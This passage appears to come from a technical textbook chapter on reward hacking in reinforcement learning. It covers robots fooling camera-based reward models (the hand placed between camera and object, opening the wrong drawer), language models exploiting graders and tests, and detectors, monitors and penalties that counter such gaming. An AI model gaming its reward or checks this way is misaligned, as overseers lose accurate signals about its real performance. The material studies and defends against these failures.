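where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two clips. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. If the person picks the clip that the network thought less likely, training raises that clip's score and lowers the other's.

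The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, and designers still have to set it themselves in tasks that can end early.

One of the 2017 tasks was to grasp an object with a simulated hand. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the human judges saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object. From that angle, the hand seemed to be holding the object, though the agent had not learned to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

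The reward model had predicted people's choices correctly, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the error. Depth cues fixed this by giving people better evidence, but they resolved only one ambiguity and would not show whether a grip was firm. The BIRD raters had a similar difficulty judging from video whether a robot's tool was touching a patient.

### From camera image to reward

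People cannot score every episode of a long training run, so researchers increasingly score episodes with models pretrained on large collections of images and text. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which one network converts the camera image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a written goal. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when the image and text match. A goal such as "drive safely" gives a weak signal because it doesn't describe any particular scene.

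Newer models train on robot videos. A success detector estimates whether the task is done, and a progress model estimates how far along it is. *ProcVLM* (2026) describes two widely used progress models. Robo-Dopamine compares images from before and after a movement and predicts the progress gained or lost. Robometer learns from progress and success labels on single frames and from comparisons between whole attempts.

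Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Their program works as follows:

1. The arm attempts the task for 300 control steps.
2. The program takes eight evenly spaced frames from a camera facing the scene.
3. Robometer receives the frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and estimates the probability of success at each frame.
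4. The estimate for the last frame becomes the reward for the whole attempt. All earlier steps earn nothing.
5. After 126 attempts, the learning algorithm PPO updates the policy. The cycle repeats 40 times, for 5,040 attempts in total.

Developers also use learned scores to improve vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are general robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 ways of scoring robots. One is RECAP, the method used to train the VLA model π*0.6. It trains a network to predict returns, uses the predictions to mark which actions did better than expected, and gives the policy these marks during training. Another method, EVOLVE-VLA, adds up a model's progress estimates and uses the total both as the reward and to decide when an attempt ends. If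 the total wrongly indicates success, the robot could be rewarded for a failure and stopped before it corrects itself.

### How often the scores are wrong

*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. The model gave a robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer. Errors like this weaken the learning signal. It also gave a robot 5 out of 5 for holding a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it on the towel, which rewards a failure.

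When failed attempts are often scored as successes, the agent may learn only to produce such attempts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with only a vision-language model's scores as its reward. Its predicted reward rose during training, but it never completed the task.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 scoring models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. The best models judged whole attempts fairly well. Among attempts at the same task, they gave the most complete one the highest score at least three-quarters of the time, while random choice would have picked it less than half the time.

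The models were much worse at noticing lost progress, such as a dropped object. The table covers the seconds in which progress actually rose or fell.

| Model | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), one camera | 52% | 16% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), several cameras | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown pairs of frames | 36% | 33% |
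| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole sequence | 24% | 74% |

A common test misses this weakness because it measures only whether predicted progress rises over time in videos of successful attempts. Time and progress increase together in these videos, so the test can't distinguish a model that tracks the task from one that tracks only elapsed time. Robometer scored 0.83 out of 1 on this test, while a clock that ignored the video scored 1.

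Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect. General-purpose models detected dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. None of the 27 models could report that the camera view was insufficient. Most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress when the view showed nothing relevant to the task.

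### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues showed the effects of training with such errors in a drawer task where the upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the arm did not open the middle drawer far enough and opened the upper one by more than 20 millimetres. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

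| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published method rewards predicted progress, subtracts a small penalty for each step and ends the attempt once the success estimate exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded this threshold in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of real successes.

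The same pattern appeared on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement.

Robometer scored opening the right drawer only slightly higher than opening the wrong one. On the starting policy's attempts, its average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 across all attempts. Most failures barely moved anything and scored low, so an agent could raise its reward by opening either the right drawer or the wrong one instead.

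Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each attempt's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If every attempt earned the average score for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%.

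The problem did not show up in standard accuracy figures. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to tell from successes. When the comparison included only wrong-object failures, the success scored higher 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These experiments used small policies built for one task, which let the researchers repeat each training run. They show that the exploit occurs with two reward models that developers also offer for general robot training, but they don't show how often it occurs when the policy is a VLA model. Liang and colleagues report a related failure in a VLA system that used a model to choose between candidate actions. When instructions were designed to cause mistakes, a poorly matched model cut the simulated success of the VLA policy π0 to under a fifth.

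### What reduced the errors and exploits

Extra cameras helped when the scoring model had a separate input for each one. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine that Liang and colleagues tested improved, as did SOLE-R1. These models did better with three cameras and a poor main view than with only one good view. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single picture, did not improve. More views would directly address the 2017 grasping illusion, but they wouldn't resolve which drawer the instruction refers to.

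Touch sensors could supply evidence that cameras miss. One method in the survey, TaRL, learns rewards from tactile data, but the benchmark used only video, so its results don't show how much touch would help. Another common proposal, averaging several reward models, works best when the models make different mistakes, but Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-object failures well above the average attempt.

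Luo and colleagues got better results from a success classifier trained on earlier agents' failures than from Robometer, a general reward model. They trained the classifier for the drawer task on attempts labelled by the simulator, including attempts by policies trained on learned rewards. They then used each model as the reward for training from a different starting policy. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while the classifier raised success by 15.8 points and barely changed wrong-object failures. Multiplying the two models' scores worked about as well as using the classifier alone. However, the classifier needs labels for each new task, which a general reward model is meant to avoid.

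The other repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the program renders the frames again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and gives the new frames to Robometer. An arm that opened the upper drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same as with the simulator's own measurement. The method would not detect a robot mishandling the correct object, and it would hide useful work if the robot had to move an unnamed obstacle first.

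The designer can look for the problem before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes and checking whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the team's studies, seven of them in advance. In one, where the arm had to stack a red cube and a similar cube lay nearby, training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, as predicted. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared. The designer must already know which failure to label, so the check can't detect an exploit nobody has thought of.

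### Using a model's judgment only as a potential

Two papers from 2026 propose keeping a separate reward for success and using a learned model's judgment only as a potential function. Because of policy invariance, the model's mistakes then don't change which policies are best.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a system for simulated robot arms. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience. A small vision-language model receives each pair with a one-line goal, describes the differences and picks the image closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these answers using the Bradley–Terry formula. The program maps the score to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and sets it to zero in terminal states. After each update, it recalculates the shaping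 rewards in the agent's stored experience.

The vision-language models were often wrong. Across seven tasks, they correctly ordered 48% to 75% of the pairs for which they gave a preference. Always choosing the same side would have scored about 50%. In the four tabletop tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second.

Müller and Kudenko ran each method five times per task. On the five tasks with better-than-chance labels, the potential sped up learning compared with the success reward alone. Adding the learned score directly to the reward helped about as much on two of these tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. On the two tasks with chance-level labels, the potential still helped slightly. In a further test on opening a door, they replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. Agents learned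 slowly at first but still managed to open the door.

All of these agents also received a correct success reward, which the simulator calculated from the object's position. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in that reward. If the success reward comes from a detector that accepts the wrong drawer, opening that drawer can remain one of the best policies. Müller and Kudenko did not test physical robots, where reliable success rewards are harder to obtain.

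Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model split a task into subgoals and score how close the agent is to the current one. They checked that shaping left the best policy unchanged on a problem with three states, using potentials up to 20 times the size of the task reward. In their only training experiment, a small grid game with a locked door, they switched the shaping off because calling the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their computer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the shaping helps an agent learn.

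Their formula also has a gap when the subgoal changes. For a move from state $s$ to $s'$ under subgoal $g$, the shaping term is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g).$$

Suppose the agent finishes a subgoal with a score of 1, and the next subgoal starts with a score of 0. The agent gets credit for the 1, but the next step subtracts only 0, so the two terms don't cancel and the agent keeps a bonus. If the language model keeps issuing easy subgoals, the agent could collect such bonuses repeatedly. The three-state check could not reveal this because its potentials depended only on the state. The terms cancel again if the first one uses the new subgoal $g'$, which gives $\gamma\,\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g)$.

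## Comparing reward with real performance during training

Training software plots the agent's reward, which rises whether the agent is learning the task or exploiting a flaw. The basic test for reward hacking is to also plot an outcome that the agent doesn't train on. If the reward rises while the outcome stalls or falls, the agent has probably found a way to earn reward without getting better at the task.

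The outcome can also fall while the reward stays level, and someone watching only the reward might think that training had levelled off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, recommends tracking the reward alongside warning signs such as a growing gap from held-out results, longer answers, sudden bursts of particular keywords, and a learned reward that drifts from human judgments.

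### Choosing and logging the outcome

Bista recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. Since the agent doesn't have to learn from these metrics, they can be as sparse as the designer likes. For the robot vacuum cleaner, a good metric is the share of episodes that end with the battery charging.

The outcome measure should also rely on different evidence than the reward does. If both depend on the same success check, a fault in the check raises both curves, as it did for the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle. If the vacuum cleaner's reward depends on its position, the outcome measure could use the charging current instead.

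Small samples can hide a real change or suggest a false one. If a policy succeeds half the time, a success rate measured over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a drop from 50% to 43% may be due to chance. With 400 episodes, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

Logging each reward term separately shows where the reward comes from. For the vacuum cleaner that shuffled back and forth until its battery died, the logs would show a return of 10 from the progress term and 0 from docking. *What Broke & Why* recommends saving every episode in full, with the value of each term and the version of the reward code, so designers can re-score old episodes after changing the reward.

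Someone still has to watch the agent, because an exploit can improve the outcome as well as the reward. For example, the StarCraft agents that handed their battles to the built-in AI won more often. It helps to choose some clips at random, since the highest-scoring episodes may all show the same trick and the others may show different behavior.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests finding when a shortcut began by measuring how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), then looking closely at the interval where it increases. With 100 checkpoints, a reviewer could check every tenth one and then the nine inside one interval, about 20 in all. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints shows that the shortcut exists but not when it started. The method worked mainly on shortcuts that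 leave visible traces, such as repeated phrases in a language model's answers.

Some developers act on such reviews while training continues. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes regular audits of the agent's trajectories to catch shortcuts that the policy discovers during training and that earlier screening missed. An automated grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. That figure excludes any hacks the grader failed to recognise.

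### When a held-out measure stops being independent

Designers usually use the outcome measure to choose between rewards, settings or checkpoints, which makes it less trustworthy. Suppose 40 policies each succeed half the time, and a designer tests each on 50 episodes and keeps the best. The winner will score about 65% on average, by luck alone. If tested again on new episodes, it would score about 50%.

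Testing on new episodes doesn't help if the measure is flawed. The automated searches on HumanoidBench selected rewards by the benchmark's score and produced humanoids that flailed forward. To catch this, a designer needs another measure that hasn't been used to make any choices. Each time the designer uses that measure to pick a policy, it becomes less useful for the next check.

A measure can become less reliable during training even when it isn't used to train the system. In experiments with language models, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one monitor sometimes damaged a separate deception detector, and that training against the detector sometimes damaged the monitor. Designers therefore need evidence that a held-out measure still works late in training, such as a fresh comparison with human judgments.

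### When one reward can safely replace another

All this monitoring would be unnecessary if designers could pick a proxy that never leads the agent astray. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

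$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return and lower the true one. If no switch does this, the pair is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, and another rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

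| Policy | True return | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The second proxy never reverses the true order of these three policies, although it ranks the last two equally.

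That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms 40% of the time and only the attic 60% of the time. Its expected true return is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, and its expected return under the second proxy is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. This mixture earns a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1.4 against 1), even though the owner prefers the latter (a true return of 2 against 1.8).

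Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank every policy identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies can vary continuously, so unless the two rewards agree completely, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set contains only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

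For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. This result applies to a designer choosing among twenty finished policies, but not to a learning algorithm adjusting the weights of a neural network, because the algorithm isn't choosing from a finite set.

The definition is so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even if the agent will never find any of the misranked policies, or if their true returns differ only slightly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how often hacking happens.

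### Do more capable agents hack more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments comparing reward with real performance during training. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in highway traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards of three kinds for these tasks.

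- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right quantities but undervalues one, such as the penalty for hard acceleration.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something related to the goal, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the system, such as speeds near a highway merge.

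The study trained agents on each proxy reward and measured the true reward separately. It varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In some tasks it also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of the agent's observations.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of these it dropped suddenly at a certain size. In the merging task, small networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 18 metres per second. If one car waits instead, the other 19 can drive at 20, so the average speed rises to 19, but the waiting car never arrives.

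In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, while few people were in intensive care. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. The true reward also accounted for the political damage of restricting people who saw no sign of an outbreak.

Checking that the proxy and true reward were correlated would not have ruled out these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes and found it was positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred, though there was no hacking when the two rewards were most strongly correlated. The correlation was weaker late in training than at the start because the agent had moved to situations where the two rewards disagreed.

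The count of five in nine depends on several choices. With a Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall when agents trained for longer. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks made the patient safer but used more insulin, so some people would call the result a success. A later study of the same simulator instead treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that favoured cheaper treatment.

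### Later tests of the sudden drops

Pan and colleagues warned that reward hacking would get worse as models grew, and that sudden drops in real performance came with little warning. Later tests, mostly with language models, support only part of this.

*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of visible tests and kept another set hidden. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. In this benchmark, more capable models relied less on shortcuts because they were better at building what the task required.

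In other experiments, size made less difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using a weak automated grader. A panel of stronger models judged the larger models' answers to be better. But the grader also awarded new points during training, and the share of these that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used models that handle images and text, larger size and a better reward each reduced hacking, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters with the better reward.

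Whether a model hacks its reward depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that hacked, went back to solving problems properly, and then returned to hacking. With easier problems, one of two models never returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning, both returned sooner. The models went back to hacking when proper solutions earned too little reward, so model size alone would not have predicted the return.

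Developers may also get some warning of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began when the true reward levelled off in some models and when it dropped in others. A plateau is therefore a reason to inspect the agent, even though it may only mean that the agent has finished learning. *SimHack* (2026) estimates, before the real training begins, when detectable hacking will start. Its predictions captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate and the order of the training problems.

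These results are only indirect evidence about robots and traffic controllers, which learn from different rewards and usually use much smaller networks. They suggest that the 2022 drops were not a general effect of scale. They also fit the pattern in games, where agents stopped using exploits that were just easy as they became more skilled, but kept using those that earned more reward than the intended behaviour.

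### Detectors that compare policies

The true reward may be hard or impossible to measure during training, so Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that don't need it. Each detector compares the new policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the new policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give each action in the same situation. It treats large differences as a sign of trouble.

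The table shows how often two of the detectors scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The first detector averages the differences over the episode, and the second subtracts the smallest difference from the largest.

| Task and error in the proxy | Policies tested | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
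| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong concept | 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked on every task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The samples were also tiny. The COVID test had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so each misordered pair out of 42 changes the result by 2.4 percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies from their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. The detectors measure how unusual a policy is rather than how bad it is, so they could flag a real improvement.

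### Stress-testing the evaluator

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes testing the evaluator instead of the policy. A stress test changes something that shouldn't affect quality, such as the formatting of a written answer, while keeping the content the same. If the score changes a lot, a rise in score during training may reflect better formatting rather than better answers.

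For reinforcement learning, the paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. About 22% of the episodes flagged were false alarms, and the method missed about 18% of the episodes that experts had labelled as hacking. These figures are poor evidence for stress tests, because the paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gave the same two numbers in July 2025 for a set of six detectors that didn't perturb anything. The stress tests first appeared in January 2026, under the new title.

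Two of the original detectors compare the proxy with the true objective. One flags an episode when the ratio between them departs from its usual value, and the other when their correlation over 50 steps falls more than 0.5 below the expected level. Both automate the two-curve test, so they work only where someone can already measure the true objective. The other detectors look for unusual sequences of actions, extreme scores, odd patterns in the reward signal and tampering with the reward code. A detector for extreme scores may also flag an agent that has simply become very good.

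Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, Shihab and colleagues tuned the detectors' thresholds by cross-validation on this set. They also describe these episodes in one place as free of hacking, which can't be right if they measured recall on them. For another 13,091 episodes, they counted an episode as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those episodes to measure accuracy.

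False alarms would be a bigger problem when hacking is rare. If a fifth of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the reported figures would mean that the detectors wrongly flag 5.6% of normal episodes. If only 1% of episodes in a training run involved hacking, the detectors would raise about 8 correct alarms and 56 false ones per 1,000 episodes. A person would have to watch eight flagged episodes, on average, to find one real case.

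### Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy

A trusted policy can also limit what the agent learns in the first place. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true objective for some familiar range of behaviour. For example, higher average speed means shorter commutes when people are driving normally. The proxy stops matching the objective when the agent does something people hardly ever do, such as waiting on a ramp forever.

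"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" calls a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. This definition is less strict than the one in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022), because it ignores policies that the proxy ranks wrongly but that are still better than the base policy.

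To prevent hacking, the agent maximises its proxy return minus a penalty for drifting away:

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}.$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mu$ is the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is zero when the two policies have the same occupancy measure, and it grows quickly when the agent spends time on states and actions that are rare under the base policy.

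Suppose the base policy spends 90% of its time in ordinary states and 10% in states with a high proxy reward. The new policy spends 60% and 40%, which gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.6^2}{0.9} + \frac{0.4^2}{0.1} - 1 = 1.$$

If all high-reward states have the same proxy reward and all ordinary states have the same lower one, the average proxy reward rises by exactly one standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations, where 0.6 is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the divergence. The guarantee holds only if the new policy stays within states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits.

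Language model training commonly uses a similar penalty, but it measures how far the policy's action probabilities move from the base policy's. In tasks with many steps, this penalty can stay small while the outcome changes a lot, because small differences in action add up. A car that steers one degree further left than the base policy at every step takes almost the same actions but soon ends up in another lane. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin every time can push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

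The occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and use its output to estimate the divergence. They tested the method on three of the tasks from 2022 and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows true returns, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

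| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on occupancy ($\chi^2$) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, agents trained with the occupancy penalty achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task they achieved only 11%. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour also discourages good strategies that the base policy never tries.

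The results also show each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. A designer who can't measure the true return can't choose the strength this way or calculate $r$. The choice of strength matters less for the occupancy penalty, which worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the earlier guarantee is weak because the method trusts a single proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If $g$ is the gain in average proxy reward, in standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

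$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the example above, $g$ and $\chi^2$ are both 1, so the second term disappears and the guaranteed gain is 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

Across five environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method. This is partly expected, since they were trained for worst-case return, but Liu and colleagues also report higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations. With a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the designer can see which weights would do the most damage. Both versions need an assumed correlation $r$, and neither can guarantee anything about states the base policy never visits, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily low.

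## Searching a trained agent for failures

Training curves average over the episodes an agent encounters, so they can look good even if the policy fails badly in a rare one. After training, testers can search directly for situations in which the policy fails.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The chance that $N$ independent episodes all go well is $(1-p)^N$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05, so

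$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Stopping at 100,000 leaves a 37% chance of seeing none. By the same rule, a failure rate of 0.3% is still plausible after 1,000 episodes without a failure.

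Finding a rare failure by random testing can take more episodes than training did. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The paper also considers a car company that decides one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. By the same calculation, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the car was worth deploying.

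Failure search uses optimisation instead of random sampling. A program controls something the tested agent doesn't, such as the starting state, other agents, or disturbances during the episode (sensor errors, for example). It runs the agent, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next test.

### Adaptive stress testing

Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford and its collaborators developed adaptive stress testing for systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that some failure is almost always possible, since another car can swerve into yours at the last moment, so their method looks for the most likely failure.

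The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of failure, a model of how probable each disturbance is and, if possible, a measure of how close a run came to failing. The searcher is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the disturbances $x$, and its reward in state $s$ is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

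where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total favours likely sequences. Suppose two aircraft collide either after three manoeuvres that each have a probability of 0.1, or after one with a probability of 0.01. The first sequence adds −6.9 to the score and the second adds −4.6, so the searcher prefers the second.

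The search works as follows:

1. Reset the simulator to a fixed starting state.
2. At each step, choose a random seed, which determines the next disturbance.
3. Run the simulation to its end and add up the score.
4. Record the seeds in a tree, and return more often to branches that scored well or that the search has rarely tried.
5. After a set number of runs, output the sequence with the highest score.

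The tester can replay a failure exactly by entering the same seeds. Because the program needs only the seeds and the score, it can test software whose internal state is hidden.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system then under development for airliners. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search used 2,000 simulated runs for each of 100 starting positions and found near-collisions from 18 of those positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, conflicting messages between pairs of aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, a rare problem that the developers already knew about.

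A variant of the method runs two systems with the same seeds and rewards the searcher when one fails and the other doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 10 where ACAS X had a near-collision but the older system, TCAS, did not, and 22 where the reverse was true. A designer who has changed a reward could use the same method to find situations that the old policy handled and the new one doesn't.

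### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

A searcher can use miss distance to measure whether it is getting closer to a failure. Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that works when the only signal is whether the agent failed. Their trained humanoids failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so their method learned from failures earlier in training, when the policy was worse.

Their program trains a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions of each training episode, whether the episode ended in failure, and how far training had progressed at the time. To find a failure, the program draws many possible starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. The table shows the median effort needed to find a failure, over five agents per task.

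| Task | Episodes to a failure, random | Episodes to a failure, guided | Time, random | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

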